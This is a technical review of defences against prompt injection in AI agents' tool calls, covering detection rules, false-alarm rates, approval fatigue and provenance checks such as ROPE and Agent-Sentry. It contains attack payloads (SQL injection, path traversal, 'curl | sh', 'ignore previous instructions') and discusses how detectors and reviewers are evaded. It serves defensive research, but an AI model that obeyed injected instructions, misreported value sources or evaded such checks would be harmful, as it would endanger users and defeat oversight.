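| `printf '\033[32mPassed\033[0m'`, which prints green text | octal escapes |
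| `git commit --allow-empty-message -m ""` | empty quotation marks |

Without the weights, readers can't tell from the paper which of these commands would wait for approval. The approval prompt should show any Base64 decoded, because encoding hides the content from a human reviewer just as it does from a pattern.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard as a whole with five language models. On three benchmarks that hide instructions in tool descriptions, MCP messages or skill files (instructions that teach an agent a task), these were the average shares of attacks that failed:

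| Benchmark | No added defence | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | 75.9% | 94.2% |

On three other benchmarks, which plant instructions in web pages and documents, the models resisted at least 92.8% of attacks without ClawGuard. According to the paper's introduction, ClawGuard raised this to 100% for every model, but the results table shows 99.1% and 99.8% in two cases.

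Zhao and colleagues never ran the tests with the normaliser switched off, and they don't report how many attacks used encoded commands, so its contribution to these gains is unknown. They also automatically denied every approval request in the security tests, so an ambiguous verdict always stopped the attack. A real user might have approved the command.

The tests on harmless tasks leave the same gap. The agents kept on average 87.4% of their original success rate when every approval request was denied, and 95.1% when up to three were approved per task. For operating-system tasks, which rely heavily on shell commands, the figures were 88.8% and 94.9%. Some of that loss probably comes from other rules, such as those that hold package installations and administrator commands for approval. Running the same 166 operating-system tasks with the normaliser on and off would show how many extra approval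 requests it causes.

### Encoded forms as extra patterns

Yuan and colleagues describe no decoding step in AEGIS, which lists the encoded forms of `../` as extra patterns. This is workable for three characters. One pattern can even cover any number of layers, if it ignores letter case:

```text
(?:\.|%(?:25)*2e){2}(?:/|%(?:25)*2f)
```

The pattern doesn't depend on how many times the tool decodes its input, so it flags encoded paths even when they are sent to tools that would treat them as plain text. It would also flag a coding agent that writes a test for a web server's path checks, since the test has to contain these strings.

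Listing every spelling doesn't work for longer text. Each letter in `UNION SELECT` can be upper or lower case and either plain or percent-encoded, so it has four spellings. The whole phrase has over four million, even with a single layer of encoding. Decoding and lowercasing reduce them all to `union select`.

AEGIS also lists SQL's hexadecimal notation and `CONCAT` as injection techniques, because an attacker can use them to build a word that doesn't appear in the query. But ordinary reports usually use `CONCAT` to join first and last names. None of the six false alarms in the AEGIS test involved it, so either the pattern matches only some uses of `CONCAT`, or the 500 harmless calls included few such queries.

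### Images, tokens and hashes

Lightrun's *False positive on REQUEST-930-APPLICATION-ATTACK-LFI* reproduces a 2017 report in which an image upload set off the CRS rule for `../` and `..\`. The rule searched the whole request, which was about 800,000 characters long. A compressed image is close to random data, and 800,000 random bytes have about a 9% chance of containing either sequence.

Tool calls usually carry images as Base64, which contains no dots, so `../` can't appear in the encoded text. The false alarms return if a scanner decodes the image before searching for the pattern. Other patterns can match the encoded text. MCP-Guard's shell pattern treats `/` and `+` as word edges, so it matches a command name such as `rm` or `sh` between two of them. The chance of such a match is about 38% in a million random Base64 characters, the encoded size of an image of about 750 KB.

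An image parameter therefore needs different checks. The tool server can decode the value once, limit its size and confirm that it starts with a PNG or JPEG signature. The file name still needs a path check because it determines where the tool saves the data.

Login tokens and storage keys often contain Base64, and Git identifies each commit by a hexadecimal hash, usually 40 digits long. A rule that flags any long encoded string would block legitimate calls that contain them. ClawGuard's hexadecimal pattern requires `\x` before each pair of digits, so it doesn't match commit hashes. A separate ClawGuard component replaces recognised tokens and keys in outgoing arguments with placeholders to prevent leaks, so a tool that needs the real token in its arguments to log in will fail.

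### Payloads in several pieces

A rule that tests one string at a time can miss an attack that spans two. Suppose a tool joins its `folder` and `file` parameters with a slash. If `folder` is `..` and `file` is `notes.txt`, the result is `../notes.txt`, but neither argument contains `../`. The containment test at the tool server catches this because it checks the finished path.

A gateway can combine the arguments before matching. ai-tool-guard's *Guards* describes a prompt injection detector that joins all the strings in a call into one text. That text may differ from what the tool builds. If the detector joined `..` and `notes.txt` with a space, for example, the text would lack the slash that the tool adds. Joining unrelated arguments can also create false matches. If a newsletter tool receives the title "Trade union news" and the text "Members select a new chair", the old CRS rule for `union`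 and `select` matches the combined text but neither argument alone. ai-tool-guard also flags calls with more than 5,000 characters in total, a length that a Base64 image reaches at less than 4 KB.

On the web, an attacker can also repeat a parameter, a technique called HTTP parameter pollution, because some applications join the values and others keep only one. STACKIT's *Edge rules* lists three CRS rules for it. A JSON object that contains the same name twice causes a related problem, because one parser may keep the first value and another the last. A gateway can remove the ambiguity by rejecting calls with duplicate names, or by parsing each call and forwarding a new one built from the values it tested. Rejection should block very few harmless calls, since correctly written clients don't send duplicate names.

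An attack can also be split across several calls. An agent might write half of a script to a file, append the rest in the next call and then run it with a call that contains only the file's name. Zhao and colleagues mention commands built up over several steps as a reason to check tool calls, but ClawGuard's rules evaluate each call separately. A detector could read the script just before it runs, but the script can load other files or download more code. Holding every script for approval would constantly interrupt a coding agent, which routinely writes files and then runs them. A sandbox limits what the script can reach, however many calls it took to write.

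## False alarms: Agent Threat Rules and a scan of 19 servers checked by hand

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open format for rules that detect attacks on AI agents. The project also maintains a free collection of them, which contained 652 rules in June 2026. ATR's README includes a sample rule, shortened here:

```yaml
scan_target: mcp_exchange
detection:
  conditions:
    - field: content
      operator: regex
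      value: '(?i)ignore (?:all )?previous instructions'
```

`scan_target` names the kind of event the rule applies to, and `field` names the part of the event the rule inspects. Other rules inspect tool call arguments. In the pattern, `(?i)` makes the match case-insensitive, and `(?:all )?` makes "all" optional.

Every ATR rule must include at least one test text that should trigger it and one that shouldn't. Rules that ATR labels stable need five of each. The sample rule has to flag a request to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt, but let through a request to ignore a typo. ATR's Python engine has a command that runs these tests and reports any failure, according to PyPI's *pyATR*.

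The sample rule passes both tests but misses "Ignore the previous instructions", because its pattern doesn't allow for "the". It would also flag a customer's delivery note that says "Ignore previous instructions and use the side door". Five harmless test texts are too few to reveal such problems. Even if an author drew them at random and none set off the rule, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 52%, at 95% confidence.

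### The strict and broad modes

Since version 3.5.0, ATR has offered three modes. `hunt`, the default, runs every rule except deprecated ones and is meant for advice and evaluation. `alert` runs the stable rules and those still being tested. `enforce`, meant for automatic blocking, runs only stable rules and adds a check based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

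The README and ATR's home page both report results on 65,000 harmless samples. The false positive rate was about 0.24% in `enforce` mode (about 156 samples) and 9% in `hunt` mode (about 5,850 samples).

A collection of rules can have a 9% false alarm rate even if no single rule is bad. If each of 652 rules flagged one harmless text in 7,000, and they rarely flagged the same ones, the whole collection would flag about 9% of harmless texts. The rate therefore tends to rise as a project adds rules, even if each new rule is as precise as the old ones.

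The 0.24% rate applies only to stable rules combined with the embedding check, so a defender shouldn't expect it from every tool that uses ATR. The documentation for ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, describes a plugin that runs ATR's Python engine on tool call arguments and returns an error instead of running the tool if a rule matches. According to PyPI, that engine does only pattern matching, so it doesn't include the embedding check. The plugin also selects rules by severity, and by default it blocks on matches rated high or critical. Severity describes how much harm an attack could do, and a high-severity rule can still be wrong most of the time.

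Neither ATR page describes the 65,000 samples, so it is hard to predict the false alarm rate for a particular agent. *Evaluation Results*, by prodnull, reports that CloneGuard, another detector, flagged 22.2% of the harmless samples in its developers' own set and 43% of those in a set of MCP tool results from another project. The developers attribute the higher rate to unfamiliar types of harmless content. Tool call arguments could be just as unfamiliar to rules tuned on prompts and documents.

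### Recall on prompts

ATR also publishes its recall on attacks that other groups collected. Help Net Security reported the May figures, and the README has since added a second round:

| Test set | Attacks | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak prompts found in the wild | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| garak, all types of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
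| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0% | 0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0% | 0% |

garak is NVIDIA's tool for testing language models. ATR's earlier README explains that the wider garak set includes attacks that the patterns aren't meant to catch, such as some encoded text. The small drop from 98.0% to 97.2% came from retiring one rule.

These sets contain prompts, so they don't measure how well ATR detects `../` in a file path or a second statement in an SQL query. Most of ATR's rules also target text written for models. It has 223 rules for prompt injection and 106 for agent manipulation, but only 35 in the category that covers shell escapes and SQL injection. The LiteLLM flaw in ATR's list of covered CVEs is an SQL injection in the administration pages, not the template flaw.

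The recall figures also belong with the 9% false positive rate, because both are for the full set of rules. The README warns that `enforce` catches fewer attacks but doesn't report how many fewer. No one has measured 97.2% recall and 0.24% false alarms with the same set of rules.

Adam Lin, who maintains ATR, told Help Net Security that every rule in the evaluations had passed its own tests, including the rules that scored 0% on PromptBench and PromptInject. This is possible because a rule's author writes both the pattern and the tests, usually with the same wording in mind. ATR's list of limitations describes an attacker who politely asks the model to set aside earlier guidance, which means the same as "ignore previous instructions" but shares none of those words.

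A case from May 2026 shows the same problem with attacks on software. Microsoft's coding agent wrote four test samples for two flaws in Semantic Kernel, assuming that ATR could detect them. ATR published two new rules about two hours later. The project's home page says the agent's assumption was correct, but according to the README, the rules matched only two of the four samples.

Attacks in tool arguments are easier to detect with rules in one respect, because an SQL or shell attack has to be valid in its interpreter's language, while an English instruction can be paraphrased in countless ways. Attackers still have alternatives, such as using an absolute path instead of `../`.

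### One attack in 10,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a day and one of them is an attack. Suppose also that the rule catches the attack and that a person needs one minute for each alarm. The table applies ATR's two false-alarm rates, and the 1.2% that Yuan and colleagues measured for AEGIS, to the other 9,999 calls.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is the attack | Review time |
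|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 24 | 4% | 25 minutes |
| 1.2% | 120 | 0.8% | 2 hours |
| 9% | 900 | 0.1% | 15 hours |

Even at the strict rate, the rule raises 24 false alarms for every real one. For half the alarms to be real, the rule could flag only one harmless call in 10,000 (0.01%). Few of the test sets described so far are large enough to measure such a low rate. At that rate, the 500 harmless calls in the AEGIS test would most likely produce no false alarms.

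Precision is higher where attacks are more common. In April 2026, ATR scanned 96,096 skill files and flagged 1,302. The README lists 751 of these as confirmed malware and the home page lists 552, so either 58% or 42% of the flags were correct. Confirmed malware made up at least 0.57% of the files scanned, more than 50 times the share of attacks in the example above.

### 862 findings in 19 repositories

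getcommit.dev's April 2026 scan shows what a reviewer faces when a scanner searches the source code of tool servers. The scanner applies 14 patterns to each file, looking for code such as `shell=True` or a `fetch()` call with a variable address, and gives each repository a score from 0 to 100. It produced 862 findings in 19 repositories. getcommit.dev's reviewers checked them all by hand and judged most of them false, though they don't give an exact count.

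Eight repositories scored 100, and the reviewers confirmed no critical flaw in the production code of any of them. They confirmed one in `mcp-database-server`, which relies on the six-letter prefix check, but that server had only four findings and scored 73. `mcp-server-mysql` had 247 findings and scored 100, although all four of its critical findings were false. The score seems to measure how much code matches the patterns, so large projects with many tests do badly.

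The false findings had ordinary causes:

| What the scanner found | Why it was harmless |
|---|---|
| `multipleStatements: true` in `mcp-server-mysql` | the text was in test scripts and a bundled database driver |
| `shell=True` in the official Python toolkit for MCP | the command could only be one of three fixed names |
| joined strings that looked like SQL in the official example servers | they were parts of descriptions |
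| a shell call in `mcp-server-commands` | the tool exists to run commands |

A repository with a high score and no confirmed critical flaw may still be unsafe. In two of the eight repositories, the reviewers left a possible request forgery for further inspection. The scanner also missed the weakness in the permission check of `mcp-server-mysql`.

To reduce false findings, getcommit.dev now excludes bundled code in folders such as `dist/`. This makes sense when the repository also contains the original source. But in a published JavaScript package, `dist/` often holds the code that users run, so a scanner that skips it could miss a real flaw.

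The 862 findings do not measure the false positive rate for tool calls. A source scanner checks code that may never receive an attacker's input, and a reviewer has to review each finding only once per version. A rule on live calls checks values but not the code that uses them, so it raises the same false alarm every time an agent sends the same harmless query. Source scans can still help operators decide where to put live rules. If a reviewer confirms that a parameter reaches a command line without a check, an operator can put a rule on that parameter until the developer fixes the code.

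Some scanners scan tool descriptions instead of source code or calls. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran Cisco's pattern scanner on 33 servers with 433 tools. It raised 27 flags, six of which Cankurt judged genuine. One false flag came from a description saying that the tool removes `<script>` tags. Another came from a tool that returns a project's name, because the pattern flags the word "name" as personal data.

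Cankurt calls this a false positive rate of about 78%, meaning the share of flags that were wrong, which is equivalent to a precision of 22%. The 21 false flags come to at most about 5% of the more than 400 harmless tools. Both numbers are correct, but Cankurt's 78% isn't comparable to ATR's 9% because they measure different things.

### Trend Micro's 4.1%

Oliveira and Fiser work for TrendAI, part of the security vendor Trend Micro, which sells products that inspect agent traffic. Their 4.1% also describes how often reports were right, but the reports came from language models instead of patterns:

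| Step | Reports |
|---|---|
| First model's reports on about 19,000 repositories | 17,558 |
| Left after the same model checked them again | just over 15,000 |
| Random sample of those | 2,287 |
| Left after a second model checked the sample | 438 |
| Confirmed by hand | 93 |

The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled reports. Of the 438 reports that the second model accepted, 56.4% did not account for the surrounding code. Sometimes the model reported an SQL injection that allowed writing to a database when the server already permitted writing. Language models can follow code better than regular expressions can, but they made the same kind of mistake as getcommit.dev's patterns.

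Oliveira and Fiser then multiply 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to estimate about 770 exploitable flaws, and in places they treat this as a number of repositories. But 4.1% is a share of reports, and multiplying it by the 15,000 or so reports from the second step gives about 610 flaws. Some repositories would have several. The true number could be higher because nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the second model rejected.

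SQL injection was the most common type among their confirmed flaws, at 26%, although Ananto and colleagues had confirmed none when they ran servers. This supports the earlier suspicion that Ananto and colleagues' test lost many database tools.

TrendAI's follow-up, *Stars Don’t Save You*, reports "confirmed security issues" in 2,259 of 9,695 servers, or 23%. These issues come from the earlier automated analysis, in which only a small share of reports were confirmed when checked by hand. The article describes no new manual check, so the 23% is better understood as the share of servers with at least one reported issue. TrendAI also found that popular servers had about as many reported issues on average as obscure ones. This comparison is more reliable than the total if false reports are equally common in both groups, but a scanner that flags more issues in larger projects could distort it too.

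### Anomaly scores and paranoia levels

The Core Rule Set for web firewalls has two settings that trade missed attacks against false alarms. The first is a threshold for a request's anomaly score. When a rule matches, it normally adds points to this score instead of blocking the request itself. A critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. After the rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if its score has reached the threshold. The default threshold is 5, so one critical match is enough to block a request unless the operator raises the threshold.

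The next table shows scores for three inputs to a search box or host lookup tool. The scores count only two critical rules, one for Unix commands and one for sensitive file names, so a full installation could add more points.

| Input | Command rule | File rule | Total | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dog & cat food`, harmless | 5 | 0 | 5 | blocks | allows |
| `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` | 5 | 5 | 10 | blocks | blocks |
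| `example.com; cat notes.txt` | 5 | 0 | 5 | blocks | allows |

Raising the threshold to 10 allows the pet shop search and still blocks the textbook attack. But it also allows the third input, which exploits the same flaw to read a less well-known file. The search and the third input both score 5 points under these rules, so no threshold can separate them.

The second setting is the paranoia level, from 1 to 4, which determines how many rules run. Level 1, the default, contains the rules that rarely flag harmless requests, and each higher level adds stricter ones. For example, one group of rules counts special characters such as quotation marks, brackets and hyphens. The level 2 rule triggers when a value contains twelve of them, the level 3 rule at six, and the level 4 rule at two. The name O'Brien-Smith would trigger the level 4 rule, which adds 3 points.

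An operator can run the rules of a higher level without counting their points towards blocking. The log then shows which harmless requests the stricter level would have affected, much as ATR's `hunt` mode is meant to do.

Anomaly scores work less well on code parameters because they treat several matches as stronger evidence of an attack than one. In a `query` argument, a long report query with comments, a `UNION` and several conditions may match five SQL rules because it is written in SQL, while a short attack such as `DROP TABLE customers` may match only one. A defender could set a separate threshold for each parameter, but for `query` a higher score would still mostly indicate a longer query.

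*Agent Threat Rules*, a rule format for tool calls, gives each rule a confidence between 0 and 1 and an action, which can be to block the call, ask for approval or log it. The detector uses the confidence together with a sensitivity threshold. Unlike severity, confidence is meant to express how likely a match is to be right. It is only useful if someone bases it on logged calls, since a person who has tested a rule on a few samples can't know whether the right number is 0.95 or 0.5.

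### Correcting a pattern or making an exception

One of the patterns in *threat rules* looks for a download that goes straight into a shell. It has a confidence of 0.95 and blocks on a match:

```text
curl\s[^|]*\|\s*(bash|sh|zsh|ksh|dash)
```

The pattern catches `curl https://example.com/install | sh`, which runs whatever the site returns. It also blocks this command:

```bash
curl -sL https://example.com/app.tar.gz | shasum -a 256
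```

This computes a checksum of the download, which a careful developer compares with the published value before installing the file. The pattern matches because `shasum` begins with `sh`. Adding `\b` after the last parenthesis fixes this, because `sh` then has to be a whole word. The corrected pattern still catches every attack it was meant to catch in which a space or the end of the line follows the shell's name.

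Other false alarms need an exception because the pattern correctly identifies what the command does. For example, the official installer for the Rust programming language is a script that users download with `curl` and send to a shell. A team that uses Rust could allow that exact command and keep the rule for everything else.

An exception should cover only the rule and parameter that cause the false alarm. If a rule for double braces keeps stopping an agent that edits Helm charts, the operator can exempt the `content` parameter of the file-writing tool from that rule. The rule still applies to `path`, and other rules still apply to `content`. The Core Rule Set supports this kind of exclusion. Exempting the whole tool would be quicker to set up but would also remove the path traversal check, which did not cause the false alarms.

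An exception for a particular agent is riskier. Sophos, a security company, found that commands from AI coding agents were triggering a rule it had written more than five years earlier to catch malicious PowerShell. The agents formatted text in a way that resembled the way attackers disguise commands. Sophos has since made the rule less prone to these false alarms. Exempting all commands from coding agents would have stopped the alarms, but an attacker who took over an agent through prompt injection could have used the same disguise without triggering the rule.

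After adding an exception, a defender should rerun the attack samples for that parameter, because an exception can disable more than its author intended. Recording which tool calls made the exception necessary also helps, because defenders can then remove it when the agent no longer makes those calls.

### When reviewers stop reading

A person who reviews doubtful calls can let the harmless ones through. But at a false positive rate of 9%, the reviewer in the example above would see about 900 harmless requests for each attack, and would probably start approving them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

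A broader rule can therefore stop fewer attacks. Suppose a strict rule catches 60% of attacks and raises so few alarms that the reviewer recognises 90% of the attacks it flags. Together they stop 54% of attacks. If a broad rule catches 90% but its many alarms tire the reviewer, who then recognises only half of the flagged attacks, the total falls to 45%. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on the reviewer and on how clearly the prompt shows the danger. The published recall figures for detectors don't measure whether a reviewer recognises the flagged attacks.

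Users may also turn the prompts off. Sophos saw a Claude Code command line with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets the agent act without asking. Sophos doesn't report why the user chose it, but frequent prompts about harmless actions are an obvious reason.

An attacker can deliberately cause approval fatigue by getting an agent to make many harmless approval requests before the harmful one. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)* lists a rule named "Human Approval Fatigue Exploitation", so the project evidently considers this a threat. A limit on approval requests per task would interrupt the attack. When the agent reaches the limit, the system should pause the task, because allowing the remaining calls would let the harmful one through.

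A defender can also choose rules based on how many approval requests someone can read properly. If that is 20 a day and the agent makes 10,000 calls a day, the rules that require approval can together flag at most 0.2% of calls. The defender can test every candidate rule on a week of logged calls, require approval for the most precise ones that fit within this limit, and set the rest to only log matches. One approval can also cover repeated calls. If a coding agent runs `npm test` forty times in an afternoon, approving that exact command once for the project replaces forty prompts, though the agent could still change what the command runs by editing `package.json`.

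## ROPE and Agent-Sentry: rules that check where a value came from

Suppose a database's owner tells an agent to run `DROP TABLE orders_2019`, and the agent sends that statement to the database. Now suppose the owner asked only for a summary of a web page about database maintenance, but the page contains a hidden instruction to run the same statement, and the agent follows it. The two tool calls are identical, so a rule that checks only the call must block both or allow both. Blocking both would stop the owner from deleting the table, while allowing both would let anyone who can get the agent to read a web page delete it.

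An ordinary log may not be enough to tell the two apart either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what an agent relied on, gives the example of a log that records a visit to a web page and a later email. The log doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. A record of where a value came from is called its provenance. ROPE and Agent-Sentry, two research defences from 2026, collect provenance and apply rules to it.

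### ROPE's rules for sensitive parameters

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, divide an agent's tools into read-only tools and state-changing tools, which alter something or send data out. ROPE lets every read-only call through. For the state-changing tools, someone lists the sensitive parameters once, before the agent goes into use. These are the parameters through which an attacker's value could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each gets a default rule:

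| Rule | Values it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | those in the user's request | a new password |
| SOURCED | those in the request or in content from a source the user named | an email recipient |
| RECORD | those in the request or in the user's own records | a product to buy again |
| EXPLICIT | none, unless the request names the target | a repository to delete |
| DEST | any file path outside credential and system folders | where to save a download |
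| FREE | all | the text of an email |

For each new request, a language model called the router adapts these rules to the task. It can restrict a parameter to particular values, and lists the sources the user named. The router reads the request, the list of sensitive parameters and some facts about the user's account, but no web pages or tool results, so an injected instruction can't influence it.

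In the deleted-table example, suppose the agent has a tool named `drop_table` whose only parameter, `table`, has the rule EXPLICIT. If the owner writes "Drop orders_2019", the router fixes `table` to `orders_2019`. When the agent makes the call, ordinary program code checks that it uses that value and allows it. If the owner asks only for a summary of the page, the router fixes no value. The hidden instruction may still lead the agent to call `drop_table`, but ROPE blocks the call because EXPLICIT then accepts no value.

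Many tasks need values that the user doesn't type. In one test task, the user says Lily has emailed a link to a shared document and asks the agent to download the document, summarise it and email her the summary. The request contains neither the link nor Lily's address. The router lists Lily as a source, and the email platform has verified who sent each message, so ROPE accepts both values from her messages. If a stranger sends an email claiming to be from Lily, it arrives with the stranger's verified address, so ROPE accepts nothing from it.

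Web pages and files usually have no verified author. ROPE therefore treats their whole text as untrusted, even if the user named the page or file.

The value must also appear whole in the trusted text, so `evil.com` doesn't match inside `notevil.com`. When a parameter takes a list, every entry has to match, so one injected recipient blocks the email.

### Agent-Sentry's comparison with harmless runs

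*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) learns which calls are normal from an agent's earlier runs. For every argument, the model has to report which earlier step supplied it and whether the model copied the value, derived it from other text or generated it. Agent-Sentry removes these reports before the tool runs.

The rule-based version then applies eleven detectors. Eight look for differences from harmless runs, and three look for signs that a call is legitimate. For a payment, they include these:

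- a warning if the account number came from a tool that never supplied one in harmless runs
- a warning if the model says it generated the account number, when it had always copied it before
- a warning if the payment follows an action that it never followed before
- a confirmation if the user's request contains every sensitive value

Any one of these alone would cause too many errors, so a program searches labelled runs for combinations of at least two. Agent-Sentry blocks calls that match a combination of warnings found only in attacks, and approves calls that match a combination of confirmations found only in harmless runs. If the evidence is mixed, it checks the values against a list from earlier harmless runs. If that doesn't settle it, a language model judges the call. Agent-Sentry allows calls that match no known combination, which makes it easier for harmless new tasks to get through,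 but also new kinds of attack.

If the model in the `DROP TABLE` example correctly reported that the statement came from a web page, at least one detector would probably warn. An operator would first have to add `query` to the published list of 21 sensitive arguments, which doesn't include SQL queries. A model under an attacker's influence might instead name the user as the source. Agent-Sentry catches simple false attributions by looking for the value in the text of the claimed source. Sequeira and colleagues concede that such checks only reduce the dependence on what the model reports.

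### LivePI's rules for the whole session

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested the OpenClaw agent, which ClawGuard also protects, and built a defence with a rule layer. Before each call, this layer records the tool type, the paths, destinations and commands in the arguments, the results of an earlier prompt-injection scan, and whether the session has accessed secrets. Several rules then check this record, without tracing individual values, and the strictest verdict applies.

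The published example is a command that downloads a script with `curl` and pipes it to Bash. Its record contains two reasons for review: the command needs approval, and the earlier scan found a suspicious phrase. The command can also count as both network access and obfuscation, which together lead to a block.

Once a session has read a secret, the layer requires human review of every call that could move data elsewhere. This is a coarse kind of provenance check. It can catch a password being sent out even if the model has encoded it, but it also holds a harmless web search made an hour later.

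### Attack success and lost work

The three teams measured different things:

| Defence | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | AgentDyn, with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases for each of four models | 0.2–0.3%, down from 37–62% | 22–45% of tasks completed, down from 37–65% |
| Agent-Sentry, rule-based version | 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks, replayed from recordings | 4.7% | 10.7% of runs blocked |
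| LivePI's defence | 169 attack cases and 899 harmless calls | 0%, down from 27.2% | 1.0% of calls reviewed or blocked |

The AgentDyn benchmark simulates work with code repositories, online shopping and everyday errands. With GPT-4o, ROPE kept 84% of the tasks that the agent completed without a defence, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it kept only 59%. That is still good for this benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks and let 0.3% of attacks succeed, while DRIFT, a defence that plans the expected calls in advance, completed 18.3% and let 3.2% succeed. Three of ROPE's five authors also helped create AgentDyn, so AgentDojo, a benchmark from another group, is a useful check. ROPE let 3.7% to 4.6% of attacks succeed there.

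Across the two benchmarks, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involves no tool call. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to an approved recipient. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be determined entirely by content that an attacker could write.

Ma and colleagues don't give a false positive rate per call. The closest figure is that 96 of 411 harmless tasks (23%) failed after ROPE refused at least one call. Some of those tasks might have failed anyway, since the agents often failed without a defence.

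Agent-Sentry's 10.7% is a share of whole runs. A run contains two state-changing calls on average, so the rate per call is probably nearer 5%. The share of runs ranges from 4.0% for a banking agent to 19.0% for a shopping agent. The abstract reports better results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with 95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but Sequeira and colleagues got those figures by testing the rules on the same runs they had fitted them to. When they tested on separate runs, the rules allowed 87.1% of harmless runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks, and the harmless figure was based on only 126 runs.

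The rules are also only partly responsible for this accuracy, because the language model judge decided 31% of the calls. On the larger benchmark, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, at least matching the rules and judge together. With an untuned prompt, it allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. The rules more clearly improve speed, cutting the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.74.

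LivePI's 0% is the weakest evidence of the three. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban wrote seven of the rules for resources in their own test, such as a cryptocurrency wallet and the firewall settings, and they warn against reading the result as general protection. They ran the defence with only one model and counted a call held for review as a stopped attack. They took the harmless calls from a separate benchmark, PinchBench. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of interruptions on similar calls is about 0.5% to 1.9%. They don't report how many tasks the agent completed with the defence on.

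None of the three tests covers SQL injection, command injection through a data parameter, path traversal, SSRF or template injection. The lists of sensitive parameters for AgentDojo and AgentDyn include URLs and file paths, but no SQL queries, shell commands or templates. The attacks get the agent to misuse tools that work correctly, for example to delete a repository. LivePI's agent has a shell, but the attackers ask it to run whole commands.

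### Reworded values and delegated decisions

Rewording an instruction does little to get it past ROPE, because the code that checks a value never reads the instruction. Ma and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrote each attack to beat the defence being tested. The attack success rate against ROPE rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on AgentDojo. Against DRIFT, another defence, it rose from 7.1% to 28.5% on AgentDyn with one of the models.

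Rewording by the agent is a bigger problem. If the user asks for a "dentist appointment" in the calendar and the agent names it "Dental check-up", ROPE may refuse the title. Such differences in wording accounted for 10 of the 96 failed tasks that involved a refusal. They would be far more common with SQL, because an owner who writes "delete the 2019 orders" hasn't written `DROP TABLE orders_2019`. PROMPT would refuse almost every query the model writes, and FREE would accept them all. ROPE therefore works better with narrow tools such as `drop_table` than with tools that take a whole query as a parameter.

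A more flexible rule would need information about how the model arrived at its wording. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a monitor with access only to a tool's inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. ROPE avoids this problem by requiring a literal match, but it also refuses some legitimate values. Agent-Sentry relies on the model's report and has to allow for the possibility that the report is false.

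Most of ROPE's refusals in failed tasks (83 of 96) instead occurred because the user had delegated a decision to untrusted content. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill using the payment instructions in it. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. If ROPE accepted account numbers from the bill, it would also accept one that an attacker had put there.

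Ma and colleagues measured this trade-off with GPT-4o-mini. A policy that accepted only values from the user's request stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18.3% of tasks. Accepting any value the agent had seen raised completion to 35.0% but let 30.6% of attacks succeed. For bills, the user could enter each supplier's account number once, so that later payments match a trusted record. Agent-Sentry's judge is more permissive and looks for passages that give the agent orders. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a forged invoice that looks normal.

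A value from a trusted source can still be the wrong one. If the owner asks the agent to drop whichever of `orders_2019` and `orders_2020` is empty, ROPE would accept either table because the request names both. A misleading comment stored in the database could then lead the agent to drop the table that still has data.

The record of origins can also be wrong. In LivePI's tests without the defence, all 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against each of five models. OpenClaw passed the model every group member's messages under the same "user" label as the owner's. An origin check that relied on this label would have accepted the attacker's values as the owner's. ROPE needs the platform to supply the sender's verified identity instead.

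### Trusted values and faulty tools

Both ROPE and Agent-Sentry assume that the tools themselves work correctly. The injection flaws in earlier sections break that assumption, because a faulty tool can turn a value into a command whoever supplied it. An origin check depends on who chose the value, and an argument check on what the value would do in the interpreter. Their verdicts can differ in either direction:

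| Argument and its origin | Origin check | Argument check |
|---|---|---|
| `x' OR '1'='1` as a customer's name, typed by the user | accepts | refuses |
| `orders_2019` as the table to delete, from a web page | refuses | accepts |
| `../../etc/passwd` as a file to attach, from a web page | refuses | refuses |
| `http://localhost:3000` as a page to open, typed by a developer | accepts | refuses, a false alarm |

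The first row matters most for agents that serve the public. ROPE assumes that the attacker can't write the user's request, but a shop's support agent takes requests from strangers. A customer who types the attack into the chat satisfies PROMPT, and only bound parameters or an argument check will stop it. An honest user can cause the same problem by pasting text that contains an attack.

ROPE's exemption for read-only tools leaves another gap. `read_query` and `git_diff` were meant only to read, but `read_query` could end another user's database session and `git_diff` could overwrite files. An operator who relied on their descriptions would exempt both from ROPE's checks. Ma and colleagues put page-browsing tools on the sensitive list and require the URL to come from an approved source, which would stop a hostile page from sending the agent to `http://127.0.0.1:8080/admin`. But if an operator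 classed the fetch tool as read-only, because fetching a page looks like reading, ROPE would allow the request.

ROPE uses an argument check called DEST for the folders where an agent saves files. DEST refuses locations such as `.ssh` and `/etc`, regardless of where the path came from. Like any check against a list of sensitive folders, it must use the resolved path.

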